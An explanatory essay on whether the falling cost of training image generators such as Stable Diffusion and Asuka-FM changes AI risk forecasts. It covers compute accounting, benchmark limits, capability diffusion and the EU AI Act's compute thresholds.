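# Does the falling cost of training image generators matter for AI safety forecasts?

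## How image generators are trained, and what a forecast needs to know about cost

Stable Diffusion is a 2022 program that generates pictures from written descriptions. Its developers trained it for weeks on 256 data-centre graphics processors, according to figures in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. In *Asuka-FM*, Rodrigo González, Olmos and colleagues (2026) report training a small program of the same kind on one consumer graphics card in about a week, for under $55.

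People who forecast AI risks watch training costs because cost affects who can build a system and how soon. Whether a fall like this one should change their forecasts depends on what each cost figure includes and whether the two generators produce equally good images.

### How the training works

Both programs are diffusion models: neural networks that turn random noise into an image step by step. Building and using one takes four steps.

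Developers first compress the images with an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers (the latent), and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. Stable Diffusion's encoder turns a 512-by-512-pixel image (786,432 numbers) into a latent of 16,384 numbers, a 48th of the size. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) argued for this step because it saves computation. Most of the bits in a digital image record detail that nobody notices, and earlier diffusion models, which worked directly on pixels, used computation on it anyway. Training the most powerful of them took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100, a data-centre chip of the time. Developers need to train the autoencoder only once and can reuse it for any number of later models.

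Next comes the noise. In flow matching, the variant that Stable Diffusion 3 and other recent models use, the training program draws random noise of the same size as the latent, picks a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

blend = (1 − t) × latent + t × noise

At t = 0 the blend is the clean latent and at t = 1 it is pure noise.

The network then learns to undo the mixing. A separate text encoder turns the caption into numbers. The network receives these numbers, the blend and the value of t, and estimates the noise minus the latent. The training program squares the error, averages it over many images and values of t, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce it. (Stable Diffusion's first version predicts the noise itself, which is much the same.) For example, if one entry of the latent is 2, the noise draw is −1 and t = 0.5, then the blend is 0.5 and the correct output is −1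 − 2 = −3. Subtracting t times that output from the blend gives 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, the clean value. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) uses this formula to estimate the finished picture partway through.

The tutorial *Diffusion Models* (2025) summarizes image generation as "noise in, data out". The program starts from pure noise and a prompt, uses the network to estimate the clean latent, and moves the blend a small way toward that estimate. It repeats this some tens of times before the decoder produces the pixels. A single large step would give a blurry image, because pure noise is compatible with many pictures and the network's first estimate is an average of them. Each small step narrows the range of possible pictures.

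Developers rarely build every component themselves. Stable Diffusion used a pretrained text encoder, and Rodrigo González and colleagues took their autoencoder and text encoder from other developers and used captions written by a much larger model. Training "from scratch" therefore means that the image-generating network started from random values. The reported cost excludes what others spent on the pretrained components.

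### Training, fine-tuning and running

Training from scratch is one of three costs that are easy to mix up. The second is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a small set of examples, such as images in one artist's style, for a small fraction of the original cost. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) counted over 4,000 text-to-image models and repositories on the Hugging Face Hub, a site for sharing models, and found that most of the popular ones still used the Stable Diffusion architecture. The thousands of models in circulation therefore don't show that thousands of groups could afford to train one from scratch.

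The remaining cost, running the finished model, is now tiny. *Asuka-FM* produces a 512-pixel image in a quarter of a second on an A40, a data-centre card that rents for $0.40 an hour, so a dollar buys about 36,000 images. Rombach and colleagues report that in 2021 a leading pixel-based model took about five days to produce 50,000 images on a single A100, or more than eight seconds each.

The distinction matters for safety because anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Someone who wants a capability that such a model already has needs to pay only to run it, or at most to fine-tune it. Cheaper training from scratch therefore makes the most difference to capabilities that nobody has released.

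### FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars

Researchers report the resources used in training in FLOPs, GPU-hours or dollars. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a step of arithmetic such as a multiplication, and a training run's compute is its total number of FLOPs. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. Researchers usually calculate the dollar cost by multiplying GPU-hours by a rental rate.

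FLOP seem the most objective of the three, but the count depends on a convention. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per network parameter for each token (a patch of image or a piece of a word) processed in training. To save memory, Rodrigo González and colleagues had the card compute some intermediate results twice, which raises the figure to seven. Their run therefore comes to 56.27 EFLOP (1 EFLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOP) without the repeated operations, or 65.65 EFLOP with them.

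Training FLOP and training time need not fall by the same proportion. The group reduced FLOP partly by dropping three quarters of the image tokens in the middle layers of the network. By calculation, this cut FLOP to 47% of the original, which would make training 2.1 times as fast if time fell in proportion. The measured speed-up was 1.67 times, because a processor also spends time moving data in and out of memory, handling the text and launching each operation, and none of that shrank in proportion.

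The amount of work done in a GPU-hour also varies by card. The RTX 4090, a consumer card, and the A40, a data-centre card, have similar rated speeds, yet the RTX 4090 did the same job almost twice as fast, which the group attributes to its larger on-chip cache and faster memory. It was also cheaper to rent, at $0.33 an hour. The same training steps would therefore have cost about 2.4 times as much on the A40, for the same FLOP. An hour on an H100, a stronger data-centre chip, cost $2.89 in the paper's price list, close to nine times the RTX 4090's rate.

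Passing the training images through the ready-made autoencoder took 12.2 hours, which the group includes in its totals for hours and dollars but not for FLOP. Readers of a claim that training has become many times cheaper should therefore check whether the number refers to hours, dollars or FLOP.

### What the quality scores measure

A drop in training cost means little if the images also got worse. Comparisons of image generators often use three scores, none of which is a neutral measure of quality.

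FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a large set of generated images with a set of real ones. An older image classifier, Inception-V3, converts each picture into a list of numbers, and the score measures how far apart the two sets lie:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of the real and the generated lists, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the entries vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting table. A lower FID is better. The classifier's numbers closely track the object categories it learned from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, showed that matching the mix of categories in the two sets lowers FID substantially without improving any of the pictures. In one case, a generator with a component pretrained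 on ImageNet matched a rival's FID, although people rated the rival's images higher. FID also shifts with the number of images and the details of the implementation, as *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out, so two published values can differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

Unlike FID, GenEval measures whether an image matches its prompt. It uses 553 short prompts in six groups: one object, two objects, a count, a colour, a relative position, and two objects with a colour each. An object detector checks whether the image contains what the prompt named, a second model checks colours, and each image is marked right or wrong. The final score, from 0 to 1, is the average over the six groups. Ghosh and colleagues found that the automatic verdicts agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while annotators agreed with each other 88% of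 the time.

That was in 2023, and the detector has become less reliable as the images have changed. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, call this benchmark drift. According to their figures, as cited in *UniEvo-VL* (2026), people judged 96.7% of the images from one of Google's models correct, while GenEval passed 82.1%. In *EPIC* (2026), a second check by a language model accepted 190 of 227 images that GenEval had failed. These cases suggest but don't prove that GenEval underrates strong models more than weak ones. If it does, it will make a cheap model look closer to an expensive one than it is.

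DPG-Bench, from *ELLA* (2024), tests how well image generators follow long prompts. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, which are dense descriptions of scenes with many objects, attributes and relations. The generator being tested produces four images for each prompt, and a vision model answers a series of questions about them. The score, out of 100, is the average share of right answers. An ugly image can still pass every question. *DynEval* (2026) criticises such tests for leaving out visual quality, an omission that would benefit a small model that gets the objects right but the textures wrong.

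### Why training gets cheaper

The dollar cost of reaching a given level of quality is the number of FLOP required times the price per FLOP. This cost can fall because hardware price-performance improves, so a dollar buys more compute, or because algorithms become more efficient, so a given capability takes less compute. The two effects multiply. Suppose a run needs 100 units of compute at $10 a unit, for a total of $1,000. If a better method halves the compute and newer chips halve the price, the run needs 50 units at $5 each and costs $250, a quarter of the original.

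Hardware and algorithms have improved at quite different rates. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz estimate that hardware price-performance doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. They also estimate that from 2012 to 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed to classify ImageNet photographs with 93% accuracy every nine months. Over four years, those rates multiply to a fall of about 160-fold, with algorithms contributing a factor of 40 and chips a factor of 4. This roughly matches the actual price of such a classifier, which they report fell at least 200-fold, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. However, these figures are for systems that label images, which is a different task from generating them.

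"Algorithmic" is slightly misleading here. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, prefers "software progress" in its newsletter because it thinks much of the gain probably comes from better training data and comparatively little from new algorithms.

To measure progress in chips and software together, forecasters use effective compute, which is the training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. A developer that uses 10²⁴ FLOP with methods five times as efficient as the base year's has 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute. The definition works best when an improvement reduces the compute needed by the same proportion at every size of training run, but some improvements reduce it by more on large runs than on small ones. The definition also works poorly for distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger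 one. Epoch AI notes that distillation makes an existing capability cheaper to copy but doesn't raise the highest capability achievable with the largest available budget.

### Two kinds of forecast

Training cost affects two kinds of AI risk forecast in different ways. A timeline forecast estimates when a capability will first exist anywhere. It depends on the biggest budgets in the field and how much effective compute they buy. A forecast of how capabilities spread estimates when many actors will have a capability that only a few have now. It depends on how fast the price of an existing capability falls and whether anyone will publish the model.

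Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today and the cost of any given capability halves every year. A group with $1 million can afford it once the cost has fallen a hundredfold, which takes a little under seven years. Heim and Pilz call this spread to more groups the access effect. The same rate of decline also gives a company that keeps spending $100 million per training run ten times the effective compute after about three years and four months, which they call the performance effect. If the company raises its budget in the meantime, it reaches that tenfold gain sooner, but the small group's wait stays the same.

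There are three main views on what cheaper training means for AI safety forecasts. The first is that it will put dangerous capabilities within many actors' reach, even if the leading developers keep their own models private. The second is that the biggest spenders benefit from the same savings, so cheaper training mainly strengthens the leaders and brings the next dangerous capability sooner. The third is that image generators are the wrong systems to watch, because the forecasts that matter are about language models, and savings on training image generators may not carry over.

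## The view that cheap training will put dangerous capabilities within many actors' reach

Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to have matched its performance for a tenth of the price. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this example to illustrate the access effect, the spread of a capability to more actors as training gets cheaper. Its other example is the cost of training an ImageNet classifier, which fell from over $1,000 to $5 in four years.

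For people who worry about the spread of dangerous AI, these examples show where more powerful systems are heading. The argument has three steps:

1. The cost of training a model with any fixed capability keeps falling.
2. A capability is dangerous because of what it lets people do, however good the best models are at the time.
3. So there is a date after which small groups, and eventually individuals, can train a model with a given dangerous capability, even if every leading developer keeps its own models private.

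### Does the cost keep falling?

Pilz and colleagues express the relationship between money and performance in a short formula:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on compute, f_h converts dollars into FLOP, and f_a converts FLOP into p, the performance of the finished model. As chips and algorithms improve, the spending i needed to reach a fixed performance p falls each year.

However, a cost can fall every year without ever becoming small. Suppose a capability costs $100 million, then $60 million, then $50 million, then $48 million. That fits the formula, but no individual will ever be able to pay for it. To predict when individuals could afford it, you also have to assume that the cost keeps falling by roughly the same proportion each year. The two examples fit that assumption so far. The price of the image classifier fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year and the price of GPT-3's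 performance by about 3.2, counting chips and algorithms together. But these records cover only four years and two years, and the GPT-3 figure relies on Mosaic's own claim.

In the paper's conference version, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) follow an imaginary "Capability X" as it spreads through three groups. Large compute investors, who spend heavily to advance the frontier, get the capability first. Companies that spend substantial sums on training but don't try to lead the field get it second, and individuals, academics and small collaborations get it last.

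The illustration assumes that each group's spending stays constant, that everyone has access to the same methods, and that nobody uses anyone else's models. In practice, developers keep some of their best methods private, which makes the last group wait longer, and some publish their models, which ends the wait immediately. Large training runs also require skilled engineers as well as compute.

### Why an absolute level of capability matters

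The second step is easiest to defend for biological weapons. If a model can help someone design a toxic agent, the agent will be just as toxic even if another company has a better model. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein predictor might not make it easy to find a cure for an agent designed with a somewhat weaker one.

Deception works in a similar way, because an image only has to be good enough to fool its audience. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) cites an experiment in which people tried to spot faces made by StyleGAN2, an image generator with fewer than a billion parameters. They were right about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who wants to deceive people with fake faces therefore gains little from a much better generator.

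The argument is weaker for cyberattacks. A model that finds software flaws is dangerous while those flaws remain, but defenders with stronger models may fix them before the capability spreads. The capability could then be fairly harmless by the time an individual can afford to train a model that has it.

Pilz and colleagues also consider models that nobody can reliably control. Even if the first developer to build one recognises the problem and never uses it, more and more other developers become able to build the same thing as training gets cheaper. The danger comes from the number of developers, even if none of them means any harm, because only one has to be careless.

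Some dangerous capabilities may never have needed much compute. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's total. They think tools of this kind could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons. *Asuka-FM* took about 6.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, two thirds of AlphaFold's total, on one consumer card. Compute is therefore no longer much of an obstacle for specialised tools of that size, and people are held back instead by a lack of data, skill and access to a laboratory. However, Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, where the cost of compute still matters.

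### Image generators as a precedent

Image generators seem to be at least one example of a capability moving from a company's cluster to a home computer. Stable Diffusion was trained on a cluster of data-centre processors in 2022, and *Asuka-FM* was trained on a single gaming card four years later.

How good a precedent this is depends partly on whether the two programs make equally good images, and partly on what counts as training a model alone. *Asuka-FM* relied on pretrained components and on captions from a much larger model. An individual training a dangerous model would benefit from similar help, but could get it only if someone had published suitable components. The precedent is therefore stronger for capabilities that can be built from published components than for those whose components the leading developers all keep private.

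Fake images caused harm before training became cheap. Puri notes that the original DeepNude app, which turned photographs of women into fake nudes in 2019, used a variant of pix2pix, a model light enough for widely available hardware.

### What people can already do with small models

Puri, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, supplies the most detailed evidence that serious harm doesn't require a large model. He collected test results for over 5,000 language models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face and averaged each model's scores on six tests. He then looked at how large a model had to be to pass a given average. For an average of 35%, the size fell about tenfold in a year. (The best model on the leaderboard averaged 52%.)

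He also estimated how much computing several kinds of attack would take. He chose real cases of disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and deepfakes, and broke each one into the texts, images and audio clips an attacker would have to generate. One was an automated campaign around the Brexit vote, with about 50,000 to 100,000 posts. He measured the work needed for each item on a V100, a data-centre chip first sold in 2017, assuming models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

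For every campaign, a single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop chip could handle most of the range of estimates. Ten V100s, which Puri says would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would cover even the highest estimates.

This evidence has two gaps. High test scores don't guarantee that a model is useful, because developers can tune models to the tests, and Puri accepts that nobody has fully proven models of this size could carry out the campaigns. More importantly for the argument about training, the attackers Puri describes download a finished model and run it. Smaller models cost less to run but not necessarily less to train, because developers often improve them by training them for longer or on the outputs of larger models.

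Puri's results support the claim that danger depends on a model's absolute level of capability, and that a low level is enough for some harms. They don't show that attackers could have trained the models themselves, though attackers wouldn't need to for the attacks he studied.

### Training compute thresholds

Cheap training also threatens training compute thresholds, which governments have started to use to regulate AI. A training compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a law or agreement imposes duties or a ban. Thresholds are attractive because developers can estimate their compute fairly easily before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's capabilities.

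The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page (text as of July 2026). The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

A lower threshold helps developers work out whether their model counts as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set it at 10²³ FLOP for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission says that image models usually have a narrower range of abilities than language models, but it includes text-to-image models because they can produce a wide variety of pictures. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July update from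 the law firm Mayer Brown, still gives the 10²³ figure.

Developers whose models exceed only the lower threshold have lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of their training data. The guidelines aren't binding, and they allow exceptions. For example, a model that only sharpens images isn't general-purpose even if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model could count as general-purpose even below 10²³ FLOP.

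The *Asuka-FM* run used about 1/1,500 of the compute at the lower threshold (10²³ FLOP) and 1/150,000 of the compute at the upper one. At the same price per FLOP, reaching even the lower threshold would cost roughly $80,000, which a small company could afford but most hobbyists could not.

### Barnett's failure point

The EU's thresholds impose duties, while *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers a threshold that would work as a ban. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asks whether governments could still stop the development of more advanced AI if they later decided they had to.

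Under the agreement he has in mind, states would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute. To enforce this, they would move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and inspect one another's facilities. People could still use existing models.

Such an agreement works only while training a dangerous model takes a cluster large enough for inspectors to find, and while any model trained below the threshold is safe. Better algorithms undermine both conditions by reducing the compute a dangerous model needs. Governments then have to lower the threshold, and at some point developers can train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. In Barnett's example, compute-based governance would likely become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

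He uses "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to cover models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help someone build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. This broad definition makes the failure point arrive sooner, because a model that speeds up AI research would qualify before anything capable of mass harm existed.

Most of the world's AI computing power currently sits in relatively few large data centres, which makes tracking it feasible. Training on a single consumer card is harder to track because those cards are in people's homes. Barnett also classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Even if a government confiscated chips, researchers everywhere would still know the published methods.

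### When would it fit on one card?

A rough calculation shows how far away this point might be. An RTX 4090 has a rated speed of about 165 trillion operations a second for arithmetic common in training. Running for a year at 75% of that speed, it would do about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The 75% figure is somewhat optimistic, since the *Asuka-FM* run averaged about two thirds of the rated speed. Renting the card for a year at $0.33 an hour would cost about $2,900.

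Suppose that some dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. That is 2,500 times what the card can do in a year. If algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of r each year, the number of years until it fits is

years = ln(2,500) / ln(r)

Barnett cites estimates of r from 3 to 60. The table adds a middle value of 10 and two variations, one in which the actor has ten cards and one in which the capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The 10²⁶ figure is relevant because leading models have passed it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first to do so, in February 2025.

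| Fall in compute needed per year | 10²⁵ FLOP, one card | 10²⁵ FLOP, ten cards | 10²⁶ FLOP, one card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.1 years | 5.0 years | 9.2 years |
| 10× | 3.4 years | 2.4 years | 4.4 years |
| 60× | 1.9 years | 1.3 years | 2.5 years |

The rate at which training costs fall makes more difference than anything else in the table. Having ten times as many cards saves about two years if costs fall by a factor of 3 each year, but only about seven months if they fall by a factor of 60.

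The calculation also leaves out several things, including memory. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes. A common way of training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the card has to hold the parameter, the latest correction to it and some running averages. That leaves room for about 1.5 billion parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. A larger network can keep some of its numbers in the computer's main memory, but moving them back and forth would slow the card to far below 75% of its rated speed. For the capability to fit on the card in practice, the network has to get smaller as well as take fewer operations to train.

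Data may be another obstacle. Pilz and colleagues assume that everyone has enough of it. An individual can download plenty of text and images, but may not be able to get the specialised data that a dangerous capability would require.

The rates could also slow, and not every estimate falls within Barnett's range. In 2023 Pilz and colleagues cited forthcoming work in which the compute needed to train language models halved every 10 to 25 months. A 2,500-fold reduction takes a little over 11 halvings, so at those rates the capability would fit on one card in 9 to 24 years.

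Other omissions make the estimate too late. One is that consumer cards will improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses a figure of 1.3× a year for growth in the compute that a dollar buys. If consumer cards at a constant price improve at that rate, the 7.1 years in the table become 5.7.

Using a model also takes compute, and some current systems do better on hard problems when they run for longer. Barnett notes that if a capability becomes dangerous only with very large amounts of running time, it may remain confined to big clusters that governments can already watch. Someone could then train the model at home but be unable to do much harm with it.

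Most of these points are reasons to expect a later date than the table gives. The table's figures are best read as estimates of when compute will stop being the main obstacle for an individual, which may be years before anyone trains such a model at home.

### Lowering the threshold

One reply is that governments can lower their thresholds as training gets cheaper. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by 3× a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has to drop to 10²³ in a little over four years to still cover models with the same capability. At 10× a year, it has to drop that far in two years.

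However, regulators currently have reasons to raise the compute threshold. Epoch AI projected that the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP would grow from about 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030, and concluded that regulators would have to either handle many models or raise the threshold over time. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's 10²⁵ threshold within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

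The Commission has already raised the lower line once, from 10²² FLOP in its working paper to 10²³ in the final guidelines, according to the law firm comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission explained that its examples below 10²³ FLOP were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it didn't think the Act should cover. Such groups are among the last actors the access effect reaches. The decision was sensible for a law about commercial products, but it shows how hard it would be to lower the line enough to cover small groups.

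The disagreement is about what a threshold is for. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models should rise as the leading developers spend more, while one meant to catch a fixed level of danger should fall as algorithms improve, so a single number can't serve both purposes for long.

Enforcing a lower threshold also requires monitoring far more hardware. On the assumptions above, a year-long run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 2,500 RTX 4090s, a run of 10²³ takes 25, and a run of 4 × 10²¹ takes one. Inspectors would have to know about every group of cards that large to enforce a ban at each level. Scher and Thiergart give a similar example for data-centre chips, in which a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024 if the compute required fell threefold each year.

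Splitting a run across several sites makes the inspectors' job harder. Scher and Thiergart imagine a state that wants to break an agreement with a run on 100,000 H100s. It could split the run across 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each, and would probably accept the cost if this made the run 30% more expensive. They warn that if people could pool consumer gaming cards in the same way, preventing it could require serious intrusions on privacy. They are somewhat reassured that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice a large pool. But a run on a single card might involve only one person, so no other insider could report it.

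Puri finds a related problem with limits on access to compute. He measured the compute used by several ordinary workloads, including predicting protein structures, transcribing customers' calls and training recommendation systems. Each needed more than any of the attacks he had studied. One biomedical experiment used enough compute to generate hundreds of millions of synthetic texts or images. A limit low enough to stop the attacks would therefore also stop a lot of legitimate research and business.

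Barnett wants governments to act before thresholds have to go that low, by tracking existing chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated, and steering small customers towards renting computing power in large data centres. He thinks governments would probably also need to restrict research that makes general-purpose training more efficient if they wanted to hold AI development back for more than a few months. Those restrictions would slow the fall in cost itself, but governments would have to forbid some research and check that rival states were doing the same.

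### Regulating capabilities directly

If compute is becoming a poorer guide to danger, regulators could look at what models can do. EU law already allows this under Article 51, which lets the Commission designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute. Puri also recommends evaluating models for abilities such as deception and persuasion, though he admits that tests go out of date quickly and that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them.

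Capability tests would avoid some of the errors of compute thresholds. They could identify a small model that is unusually dangerous and clear a large one that isn't. They are much less useful against a person training a model in private, who has no reason to submit it for testing. They also happen only after the model exists, and Barnett points out that deleting it may not be enough, because nobody has found a way to prove that every copy is gone.

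Mayer Brown describes a new EU ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has no compute threshold. It applies to companies that sell systems for this purpose or release them without reasonable safeguards, and to people who use them to make such images. Providers have until 2 December 2026 to comply. Authorities can use a ban like this to punish the people responsible and remove the apps from shops, but they can't use it to prevent someone from training or running a generator at home. It therefore suits harms that a society can detect and punish afterwards much better than it suits a single catastrophe.

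For catastrophic capabilities, Pilz and colleagues put more weight on the time between when a leading developer discovers a capability and when people who would misuse it get access. Based on the table, that might be roughly two to seven years for individuals who have to train the model themselves, if the capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP at first. Governments could use the time to control other things an attacker needs. For example, a model might explain how to make a pathogen, but most people would still have to order the DNA, and the companies that make it can screen their orders.

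## The view that cheap training mainly strengthens the leaders

As training gets cheaper, the performance effect lets the companies that already spend the most train better models on the same budget. Pilz and colleagues write f_c(i) for the performance a developer gets by spending i dollars on compute. As chips and algorithms improve,

f_c(i) next year > f_c(i) this year

When training gets cheaper, a hobbyist and the largest company can each train a better model on the same budget, so whoever spends the most still has the best model. People who emphasise this effect accept that capabilities spread, but they expect the next dangerous capability to appear at one of a few large companies.

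### Two budgets and one gain

Suppose an individual has $1,000 for a training run and a company has $1 billion. A dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, slightly less than it bought in training *Asuka-FM*. Then someone publishes a method that cuts the compute needed for any result by a factor of ten.

| | Individual's effective compute | Company's effective compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 1 million |
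| After it, same budgets | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP | 1 million |
| After it, company spends $3.5 billion | 10²² FLOP | 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.5 million |

If budgets stay constant, the ratio stays the same, but the two actors gain different things. The individual can now train a model that used to cost $10,000. Many people could already afford that, so they have probably found out what such a model can do. The company can train a model that would have cost $10 billion, and its capabilities are unknown if nobody has ever spent that much.

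Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute. The company can reach it as soon as the method comes out, while the individual needs six more tenfold gains.

In the last row, the company also raises its budget. If that budget grew 3.5× a year for three years, the ratio would reach about 43 million. The individual would still need the same six gains.

The example assumes the new method helps equally at every scale. A method that saved more on large runs would widen the gap even if budgets stayed the same.

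### How fast the largest budgets are growing

The 3.5× in the example comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which estimates that the cost of training frontier language models is rising by 3.5× a year and that their training compute has grown by 5× a year since 2020. The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 1.49× a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the 5× growth in compute, although the three figures cover different periods.

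On these numbers, about three quarters of the growth in training compute (measured in orders of magnitude) comes from higher spending and a quarter from cheaper chips. This is a problem for the strongest version of the view. Cheaper training preserves the leaders' relative advantage, but their lead widens mostly because they are willing to spend more.

Researchers didn't always expect that willingness to last. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) reported that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by only about 1.6× a year since 2015, and predicted that growth in spending would slow. The newer figure suggests that spending growth hasn't slowed yet.

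OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on compute in 2025, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Those sums cover research and running models for customers as well as training. Final training runs make up less than half of spending on research compute, according to the title of a March 2026 newsletter in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

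Epoch AI's largest published estimate of training compute is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is more than seven million times the compute used to train *Asuka-FM*. But estimates for closed models are rough. Epoch lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in one table and at less than a third of that in another list. When developers disclose too little, Epoch sometimes infers compute from a model's test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

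Developers haven't disclosed the training compute for the closed models of 2026, but the size of the data centres gives some idea of what is possible. Epoch AI puts the largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, each rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A training run that used the whole site for three months at 40% of that speed would total about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the estimate for Grok 4. An actual run could well be smaller, since companies also need chips for other work.

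This growth can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI's share was growing because its compute was quadrupling each year while the world's total tripled. Once the leaders use most of the supply, their compute can grow only as fast as the supply does. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year from a base of about $1 trillion, which Epoch considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. If the largest budgets stop growing, the ratio in the example stops increasing, but the leaders keep their advantage.

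### Why leaders would meet dangers first

Pilz and colleagues argue that most dangerous capabilities need high performance, and that the biggest spenders reach each level of performance first. By the time a smaller company can train a model with one dangerous capability, the leader may already have a model with a more dangerous one.

Part of the argument is that abilities can appear abruptly. A model's average error falls smoothly as compute grows, but its success at a particular task, such as adding three-digit numbers, can jump after a fairly small increase in compute. When that happens at the frontier, the leader may be the only developer with the new ability until costs fall further. The paper gives the example of GPT-4, probably the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which showed abilities in mathematics and coding not seen in earlier models.

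A later case fits the argument better because the ability was dangerous. A Lawfare article describes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as the first model to show a certain level of capability related to biological weapons, and treats it as an early sign of what other developers' models will be able to do.

However, Pilz and colleagues warn that developers who don't test rigorously may miss some dangerous capabilities, which are then discovered only after the public, including malicious users, has access. The exception for small specialised tools such as AlphaFold also applies here, since a university group could be the first to build one.

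### Using the time before a capability spreads

If leaders notice a danger first, everyone else gets some warning. Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time before others can reproduce the dangerous capability. They want leading developers to tell governments what they find, protect their models from theft and build defences, such as tools that find and fix software flaws. A leading company could also run far more copies of its model than an attacker could, which would help defenders even if the attacker's model were nearly as good.

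Pilz and colleagues also suggest that governments require tests for dangerous capabilities, have cloud companies check who their large customers are, and pay for defences that companies wouldn't build on their own. Some defences would need legal permission, because a program that protects a power grid might need access to sensitive networks, and one that detects AI-driven manipulation might have to read private messages.

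Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the similar idea of an adaptation buffer, the time between the first, usually expensive, demonstration of a capability and cheap access for almost everyone (The Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner*). Her article *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues that governments should use this time to adapt rather than rely on stopping the spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise recommends reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread to a given extent. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls nonproliferation "brittle" because it depends on a single chokepoint. Pilz and colleagues also want society to prepare, but they would keep restrictions available for capabilities that nobody can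 defend against.

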